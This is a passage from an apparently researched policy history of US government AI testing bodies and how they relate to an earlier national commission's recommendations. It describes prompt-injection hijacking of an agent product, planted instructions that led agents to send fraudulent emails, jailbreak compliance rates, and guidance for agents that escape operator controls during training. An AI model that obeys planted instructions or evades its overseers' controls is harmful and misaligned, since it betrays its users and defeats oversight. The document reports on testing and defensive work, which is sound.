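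The British government had meanwhile set up a Frontier AI Taskforce with £100 million to study and test advanced models. Before its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023, it published a list of safety practices for frontier AI companies, including model evaluations and red teaming, and asked leading companies to publish their own policies. In the week before the summit, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Britain would turn the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute.

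Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American institute in London on November 1, during the summit. The Commerce Department presented it as a way to carry out the executive order. The institute would develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, and provide environments for researchers to evaluate new risks. In May 2024 the institute published its strategic vision, which also starts from the order. Neither the announcement nor the vision credits the Commission.

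The vision does repeat the Commission's argument that safety leads to trust, and trust leads people to adopt AI. In March 2020, the Commission told Congress that better measurement at NIST would build "the confidence and trust needed to expedite technology adoption". However, the 2019 standards plan also made trust an aim, and anyone asking a government to pay for testing has good reason to say that it will help industry.

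The best explanation of the institute's founding is therefore that company evaluations, the British example and the rapid spread of ChatGPT created demand for it, and that NIST was the obvious place for the work because it already had an AI mandate and a published framework. Congress and NIST put these in place between 2019 and 2023, and the Commission had supported them.

### Where the commissioners and staff went

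Jason Matheny is the most important personal link. He joined the White House in March 2021, the month the commission published its final report, and worked on technology and national security for the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. He left in July 2022 to run RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the government.

He was therefore outside the White House when Biden's staff wrote the order, but he had some involvement in it. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had helped draft the order, including the requirements for developers of powerful models. Those requirements were the part of the order that least resembled the Commission's recommendations. Politico reported in the same article that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on catastrophic risks from AI, had given RAND more than $15 million that year.

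Matheny's interest in such risks predated the Commission. He published *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2007, and had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford center that studied threats to human survival. He may have carried ideas from the Commission into the government, but it is at least as likely that he brought the same concerns to both, in which case the Commission was not the source of the policy.

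CSET, Matheny's former center, is a second connection. Ben Buchanan, who had tested GPT-3 on disinformation there, became the White House's special adviser on AI and helped lead the work on the order. He had not been a commissioner, and his CSET experiment was closer to the institute's later work than anything in Chapter 7.

Eric Horvitz, who led the Commission's work on responsible AI, stayed at Microsoft as its chief scientific officer. In September 2021 Biden appointed him to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which gave him a formal channel to the White House. Microsoft was also one of the seven companies that made the July 2023 commitments, along with Amazon and Google, where two other commissioners had held senior posts. These positions gave Horvitz opportunities to influence the order, but they are not evidence that he did, and nothing in the order's wording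 points to *Key Considerations* in particular.

Much of the Commission staff's work continued at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that Eric Schmidt founded in October 2021 as the Commission was closing. Yll Bajraktari, the Commission's executive director, became the project's president, and other staff members moved with him. The project could promote the Commission's recommendations after the Commission closed.

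In November 2023, the project and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which does research for the military, published a method for identifying the uses of AI whose benefits or harms are serious enough to deserve a regulator's attention. Officials would start with a use, such as screening job applicants, and weigh its effects, whereas the reporting rule in Biden's order started with the model, regardless of its use. The method appeared after the order took effect, so it could not have influenced the order. The method's focus on uses was closer to the Commission's thinking about testing.

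The new institute's leaders had other backgrounds. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, had been an economic adviser at the White House and had helped write the order. Elham Tabassi, its first chief technology officer, had led NIST's work on the risk framework and served as the federal government's coordinator for AI standards. Paul Christiano, whom the Commerce Department named head of AI safety in April 2024, had founded the Alignment Research Center, which tested GPT-4 for OpenAI.

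None of the three had been a commissioner. If NIST took ideas from the Commission, the best-documented route is through Tabassi, who had worked on the document that names the Commission. Christiano brought the methods of evaluators who worked with AI companies.

### The words that testers share

The Commission and today's testers both use the terms TEVV, red teaming and justified confidence, but all three are older than the Commission. A Pentagon working group on autonomous systems had TEVV in its name by 2015 and published a research strategy under that name. NIST's use of the acronym in 2023 therefore shows that it drew on the same engineering tradition, but not that it took the term from the Commission.

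#### Two schools at NIST

The February 2024 comment *Envisioning a Thriving Ecosystem for Testing & Evaluating Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) distinguished TEVV from "evals" and described two other schools of AI testing. One built benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for ranking models, and the other borrowed from psychology to measure underlying abilities.

The commenters associated "evals" with AI companies and specialist groups such as METR and Apollo Research. They traced the approach to cybersecurity and considered it the school furthest from traditional TEVV. They warned that "evals" usually meant red teaming and attacks on a model, which members of other schools might not realize when they met in NIST's new consortium on AI safety. They asked NIST to set up a task force to agree on definitions.

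People in the field would have had less reason to see two separate schools if the institute's methods had come mainly from the Commission's plan. The division into two schools comes from one group's comment, but it fits the institute's hiring of Tabassi from one school and Christiano from the other.

#### The draft TEVV standard

NIST took up the problem of definitions in 2025, after the government renamed the institute CAISI. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline for an international standard, uses "evaluation" as the broad term for any documented judgment of whether something meets a set of criteria. In the draft, verification and validation are evaluations with particular goals, and testing is a method of evaluation that follows a strict, repeatable procedure to measure something. NIST also noted that AI developers often use "red teaming" in ways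 that conflict with its use in other fields, and wanted the standard to avoid such inconsistencies.

These definitions leave room for tests of dangerous capabilities. An evaluator could set the criterion that a model must not help an untrained person attack a power company's computers, then judge whether the model meets it. Validation is harder because, according to NIST, it requires knowing the user and the intended use. A developer who sells a general model does not know what each customer will do with it, and the customers do not know the model well. The Commission's plan avoided this difficulty by starting with a government buyer.

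Four years after the Commission asked it for standards and metrics, NIST proposed a general framework, with examples and a survey of methods in the appendices, rather than prescribing particular tests. It judged that AI was changing too quickly for a standard with specific technical requirements. NIST had not abandoned the Commission's request, but it had concluded that agreement on terminology and procedures had to come before agreement on metrics.

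NIST took comments on the outline until September 12, 2025. It planned to write a full text, invite comments on that too, and submit the result to the private-sector committee that represents the United States in international AI standards. That committee would then decide whether to propose it to the joint subcommittee of ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies. If it did, NIST would have no more influence from then on than any other contributor. Such standards often take about three years from proposal to publication, so even with a quick start, this one would not be finished until around 2028 or 2029. It would also be voluntary.

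#### Justified confidence in a company

The phrase "justified confidence" reappeared in January 2026 in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposed institutions that would give outsiders, including skeptics, justified confidence that companies were developing frontier AI safely and securely. Independent auditors would get access to confidential information, check the companies' claims and judge their practices against standards.

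Several features of the proposal resemble the Commission's plan. Auditors would state the assumptions behind each conclusion and automatically withdraw it when those assumptions no longer held, because a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They would combine occasional deep assessments with continuous monitoring. They would also assign their conclusions one of four assurance levels, so that readers could see how much each audit had relied on the company's word. At the top level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but according to the proposal, the two highest levels are not yet feasible.

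Both groups used the language of assurance, which the Commission had taken from an international software standard. Anyone who starts from that standard will ask for precise claims, stated conditions and evidence in proportion to the stakes, which explains the resemblance more simply than direct influence does.

Brundage and colleagues also use the phrase "justified confidence" in a way the Commission had not considered. The Commission wanted commanders and officials to have justified confidence in a system they were about to use. The auditing proposal is for people who may never use the system but could be harmed by it. It covers the company as well as the model, including products used only internally. The risks it lists include misuse, theft of a model and wider social effects, as well as the system not behaving as intended.

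## What do the US institutes do that the Commission asked for, and what is new?

Since 2024, a small team at NIST has tested commercial AI models that the government may never buy, sometimes before the public could use them. The team was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump had ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

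### From agreement to result

Developers give the government access to unreleased models voluntarily, so testing starts with an agreement. The institute signed its first two agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. These agreements gave it access to each company's major new models "prior to and following their public release", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the first two agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

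The developer then provides the model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. If a commercial model refuses to write attack code, testers can't tell from the refusal whether it could have written any. Someone who steals the model or gets past its refusals could use whatever ability it has. Testers therefore measure what the model can do without its safeguards, and separately try to defeat the safeguards.

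In the first published tests, in late 2024, the institute examined a model's knowledge of biology and its skill at cyber attacks and at software and AI research. Testers asked the model questions with known answers, gave it tasks to do with software tools, and had experts probe it by hand. They compared its scores with those of earlier models because there was no agreed limit for a dangerous score.

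The developer receives the findings as feedback. Evaluators from other agencies may take part and comment, and the agreements allow tests in classified settings. NIST counted more than 40 completed evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, but the center had published reports on only a small share. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing.

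The company mostly decides what to do about a bad result. In September 2025, OpenAI said CAISI had found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with hidden instructions to the AI could have taken over the session and impersonated the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI said it fixed the weaknesses within one business day.

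In that case the company had a strong reason to act, because the victims would have been its own customers. If CAISI finds that a model helps attackers harm other people, acting on the finding may mean delaying a product, and the agreements give CAISI no power to require a delay. The government has other means, though. The Congressional Research Service reported that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, but did not link the suspension to a CAISI test.

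### Three published evaluations

#### OpenAI's o1, December 2024

The institute and its British counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 model before release and published the results in December 2024. To test its cyber abilities, the American team gave the model 40 public problems from hacking competitions, in which a contestant has to break into a practice program or crack a weak cipher. The model solved 45% of them, while the best of the older models solved 35%. It also solved three cryptography problems that none of the others solved.

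The gap between 45% and 35% is only four problems out of 40. If the 40 are a random sample of such problems, a score of 45% is compatible with a true rate of about 30% to 60%. The problems were also public, so a developer's training data may have contained some of the solutions. The three new solutions are better evidence of progress than the percentages, but neither result shows how much o1 would help someone attack a defended network.

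#### DeepSeek, September 2025

CAISI could test DeepSeek's models without an agreement because the Chinese company publishes their weights. In September 2025 it published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones, from OpenAI and Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best. One American model did about as well as DeepSeek's best across 13 benchmarks at a 35% lower average cost.

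The security tests showed larger differences. In one set, testers planted malicious instructions in material that an AI agent would read while working for its user. Agents that used DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow the planted instructions as agents that used American models, and in simulation they sent fraudulent emails and ran malicious software. This resembles the attack that the Commission's red teams would have tried on an Army report summarizer. In another test, which used a common method of getting past safeguards, the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

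CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party claims as the American models did. The hijacking result matters most to a buyer, because it concerns harm to the person using the product. The 94% figure is less informative about what a determined attacker could do, because anyone who downloads a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the results as a reason to choose American AI. The measurements may still be right, but readers have reason to want them repeated by a tester with no interest in the outcome.

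#### DualChem, October 2026

The newest published work with numerical results is DualChem, a chemistry test that Scale AI developed with CAISSI under a partnership that dates from February 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* described 600 expert-written questions about chemistry with both good and bad uses. Harmful requests of this kind are harder to recognize than openly harmful ones because the same method of synthesis may produce a medicine or a poison. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the questions. They generally answered about half correctly, and the best model answered roughly 67% correctly.

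The models also answered most questions even when they had recognized a possible harmful use. Scale's researchers expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. Scale kept the questions hidden from developers, which addresses the Commission's worry about vendors who learn the test. With 600 questions, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about four percentage points, far smaller than in the o1 test.

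DualChem was meant to help show how much a model adds to what a novice could do alone, which testers call uplift. The accuracy of a model's answers is only a rough guide to uplift, because a novice may fail in the laboratory despite a correct answer or waste a month on a wrong one. To measure uplift directly, testers give two groups the same task and let only one use the model.

### The 2024 memorandum and the TRAINS taskforce

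On October 24, 2024, President Biden tied the institute to national security by signing the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25. The memorandum made the Commerce Department the government's main contact for AI developers and asked the department to arrange voluntary, unclassified safety tests before release. According to a summary by the Center for Health Security (2024) at Johns Hopkins University, the institute had 180 days to pursue tests of at least two frontier models. The institute published reports on two models that autumn, o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which matches that number, although Anthropic had released its model two days before Biden signed.

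Lawfare reported that the tests were to cover cyber attack, biology, chemical weapons and systems acting on their own. The Energy Department was given the same job for nuclear risks, according to AIP. Other agencies had to send the institute the results of any AI safety tests they ran or paid for within 30 days of finishing them, according to JD Supra's *President Biden Signs First National Security Memorandum Focused on AI*. This would have gathered the government's test results in one civilian office, much as the Commission had wanted the Defense Department's testers to be able to read each other's findings.

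CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* paraphrases the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, as telling an interviewer that the institute concentrated on advanced AI, "especially frontier models". That focus left out most of what the Commission had planned to test. A specialist at George Mason University pointed to an older gap, writing that no environment could yet adequately test how AI breaks down in unpredictable or hostile settings.

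In November 2024 the institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chaired. The Defense Department joined through the CDAO and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and protects military networks. The other founding members were the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security with its cybersecurity agency, and the National Institutes of Health.

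The taskforce lets weapons specialists help design a test or interpret an answer without publishing the question. A NIST evaluator can write a test of textbook chemistry, but a weapons specialist knows which step amateurs usually fail at, and the government may classify that knowledge.

### The change to CAISI and the AI Action Plan

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI in June 2025, complaining that others had used regulation and censorship "under the guise of national security". CAISI kept the voluntary agreements and the unclassified tests, which were to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. Lutnick added the task of assessing foreign AI systems, including their hidden weaknesses and malign influence, and asked CAISI to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

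He could do this by announcement because the Commerce Department had set up the institute. In 2021, Congress had given NIST a general mandate to work on AI, but it had not passed a law creating the institute or defining its duties.

Trump's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, gave CAISI more to do. CAISI was to lead tests of frontier models for national security risks, working with developers, and to check the use of foreign models in critical infrastructure. With the security agencies and research institutions, it was to build a set of national security tests and keep it current. The plan also called for guidelines to help agencies run their own evaluations, meetings at least twice a year to compare methods, investment in testbeds, and recruitment of leading AI researchers. The duty to keep tests current is close to the Commission's request that NIST regularly refresh its metrics, but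 the need for it is also clear from developers' mastery of public benchmarks.

Two further items dealt with failures and attacks that occur after testing. The Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and others were to set up a center where companies could share information about AI threats, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy*. NIST was also to add AI to the government's existing guidance on responding to incidents.

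CAISI, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency carried out part of the second item in October 2026 by publishing ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that act without instruction during training or testing and get around their operators' controls. ExecutiveGov listed steps such as watching for unexpected activity, shutting the agent down, confirming that it is contained before work resumes, and notifying the government. The Commission had wanted systems monitored after fielding, while these practices have developers monitor models that may still be in development.

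### The 2026 orders and the NSA

Two presidential documents from June 2026 moved much of the government's testing work towards the security agencies.

The first was *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that Trump signed on June 2. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order rules out any mandatory license or advance approval.

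The agencies consult NIST's director about designing this process, but the order does not name him among those whom the NSA consults about a particular model. The order also covers only cyber abilities, leaving biology, chemistry and loss of control to other arrangements. In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray called putting an intelligence agency in the lead a significant choice, and expected that companies could come to feel obliged to follow the voluntary steps.

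On August 3 the White House said the framework was ready, but it did not release the document, the metrics or a starting date (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Keeping a cyber test's questions secret helps prevent developers from training for the test and attackers from learning from it. Secrecy is harder to justify for the rules on who must be asked, how long a test takes and what a developer can expect afterwards.

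The second document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) of June 5, covers the AI that the military and intelligence agencies use. Trump asked the Defense Department, the NSA and the intelligence chief for standardized TEVV methods by October 3. He also ordered a plan for computing facilities that should include an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. Officials were to begin setting up a "strategic reserve" of outside AI experts. These three requests are the closest match to the Commission's testing agenda in any presidential document, although the memorandum does not mention the Commission.

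NSPM-11 also replaced NSM-25, which had outlasted Biden's executive order by more than 16 months. In *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House called the old memorandum outdated and said it had burdened AI adoption with ideological mandates. The replacement ended the rule that agencies send their test results to the institute. The new memorandum is not addressed to the commerce secretary and does not mention NIST. CAISI's position as the companies' main contact now rests on Lutnick's instructions.

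### Money, staff and the September accord

The center had $10 million a year for all of this, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026). The Commission's funding table had set aside two and a half times as much for AI testbeds at NIST alone. The AP article also described a "tiny" division that had lost staff. A new director was hired in April 2026 and dismissed within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since then.

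The Associated Press also reported that the center had stopped publishing its research, and that in August members of Congress began asking why. By then OpenAI had called for more money and support for the center. Two former officials told the AP anonymously that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that this would let politics alter or suppress findings, while others thought that being closer to the President might bring the center more influence and money. Both are possible, and outsiders would need published results to tell which had happened.

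Meanwhile, the government asked companies to organize more of the checking themselves. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on September 29, 2026, covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. According to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, a new Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, started work in October with a 120-day deadline and told AI companies to report incidents.

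The task force met the signers on December 3. Each company agreed to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it would monitor models for unexpected access to other computer systems, all by December 31. Minimum standards for these controls are due by January 31, 2027, and a committee of each company's board should also have met by then to review compliance. The White House statement, as reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), gave CAISSI no role in this work.

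Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if the largest companies set up their own evaluation or hire outside auditors. One answer is that a government tester can have classified knowledge and does not depend on the company for its fee. CAISI could check whether the auditors' methods find what its own testers find. Nobody had announced such an arrangement by early December.

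### The Commission's list, point by point

The table marks how far the civilian and intelligence testing bodies had met six of the Commission's requests by December 2026.

| Request | Status | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards and metrics | Partial | NIST's risk framework, draft testing standard and incident practices | Agreed limits; public metrics for the White House framework |
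| Shared testbeds | Partial | A NIST testbed with hidden data | A national security test range |
| Continuous testing | Partial | Access before and after release | Regular retests with published results |
| Classified expertise | Present | TRAINS, classified tests, the NSA's benchmarks | A clear division of work between CAISSI and the NSA |
| Staff | Partial | A small team of evaluators; a planned reserve | Steady leadership and money |
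| Independent review | Absent | Proposals, and auditors whom companies hire | Outside checks on the government's own judgments |

Testbed capacity improved in July 2026, when NIST opened its AI Technology Evaluation. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the program uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. For a product like the truck finder, NIST could score every vendor's software on the same hidden photographs. The Commission wanted research centers to do this for the Pentagon. NIST's program can also serve civilian users, but it may not cover subjects such as an army's winter photographs.

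The center's size limits continuous testing. It carried out more than 40 evaluations between August 2024 and May 2026, or about 24 a year. If the five developers with agreements each released six models a year (an assumed figure), the center would have 30 new models to test and would fall behind even without repeating any tests. Agents take more work to test. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told Associated Press that testers used to check only whether a flight was correctly booked, but now have to examine every step the agent took for serious mistakes.

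The Commission asked for classified expertise indirectly. Horvitz and colleagues had suggested that a military service or intelligence agency host a shared red-team community, and TRAINS does something similar for a different kind of test.

Independent review is the weakest area. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposed that the Defense Department use federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors, while the agencies keep the final decision. The Commission had proposed the same kind of center for commercial products in 2020, also because it would be independent. The federation acknowledged that an extra assessor would take time and money.

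The accord's auditors fill a different gap, checking the companies that hire them. Brundage and colleagues wanted safeguards for this arrangement, including disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop a company from shopping for a friendly auditor, and a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry. They also warned that developers can now influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that rely on private information. Each company must have an auditor by a date agreed in December, but the White House has not announced rules on the auditor's independence.

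### What the Commission never proposed

The largest addition is government testing, before release, of a private model that no agency is buying. Several other current practices follow from separating testing from purchasing:

- Developers give the government versions without safeguards, which no customer would want to buy.
- An intelligence agency decides, against a classified threshold, which commercial models deserve special attention.
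- The government helps choose which private companies get early access to a powerful model, so that they can repair their own systems first.
- CAISI published comparisons of foreign models for the public, including a count of political claims.
- Developers have federal guidance on what to do when an agent escapes its controls during training.

The third practice uses test results in a way that the Commission's plan did not. If a model is good at finding flaws in software, a company that runs a power grid can use it to find and fix flaws in its own software before attackers get the same tool. Whether 30 days is enough depends on how fast the companies can make repairs. The federation's complaint that the order contains no public criteria for a "trusted partner" matters because early access is also a commercial advantage.

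These practices depend on developers' consent. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major developers decline to take part, officials define covered models narrowly, or the review is too short. It listed proposals for compulsory testing, including a House bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, and a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026. These were still proposals in July 2026.

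### Two readings of the turn to national security

One reading is that the government has returned to the Commission's priorities. The Commission wrote for the defense and intelligence agencies, worried about China and valued testing because it would speed up the use of AI. CAISI's tests of Chinese models and NSPM-11's requests for common TEVV methods, a test range and a reserve fit that outlook. NSPM-11 also defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions", which is close to the Commission's standard.

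The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* observes that Biden sent frontier testing through a civilian standards body, while Trump brought it in-house and made assurance a term of the contract. Trump's approach is the buyer's test that the Commission had designed. NSPM-11 also bars vendors from materially changing an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval, so the version in use should stay the version that someone tested.

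The other reading is that the institute's purpose has narrowed. The Congressional Research Service described an apparent shift from AI safety, such as building human values into models, to AI security, such as protecting models from attack. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter favors secrecy and executive discretion, and overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. The Commission shared those concerns. It devoted a chapter to them and asked for third-party centers, which nobody has built, to test systems that could affect Americans.

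The testing changed less in 2025 than either reading suggests. Before Trump returned to office, the institute was testing for biological and cyber risks and working with the NSA through TRAINS. Biden's memorandum had also asked for tests for chemical weapons risks and told the NSA to develop classified cyber tests. CAISI kept the agreements and methods after June 2025 and signed up three more companies. The October 2026 incident practices deal with agents that evade human control, a concern in Biden's 2023 order.

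The 2026 changes matter more. The NSA became responsible for deciding which models are dangerous in cyber attack, agencies no longer had to share their results with the civilian center, and the center stopped publishing. The Commission would have recognized the security agencies' role. But it also wanted common metrics that many organizations could use and check, and a classified threshold judged by one agency does not provide them.
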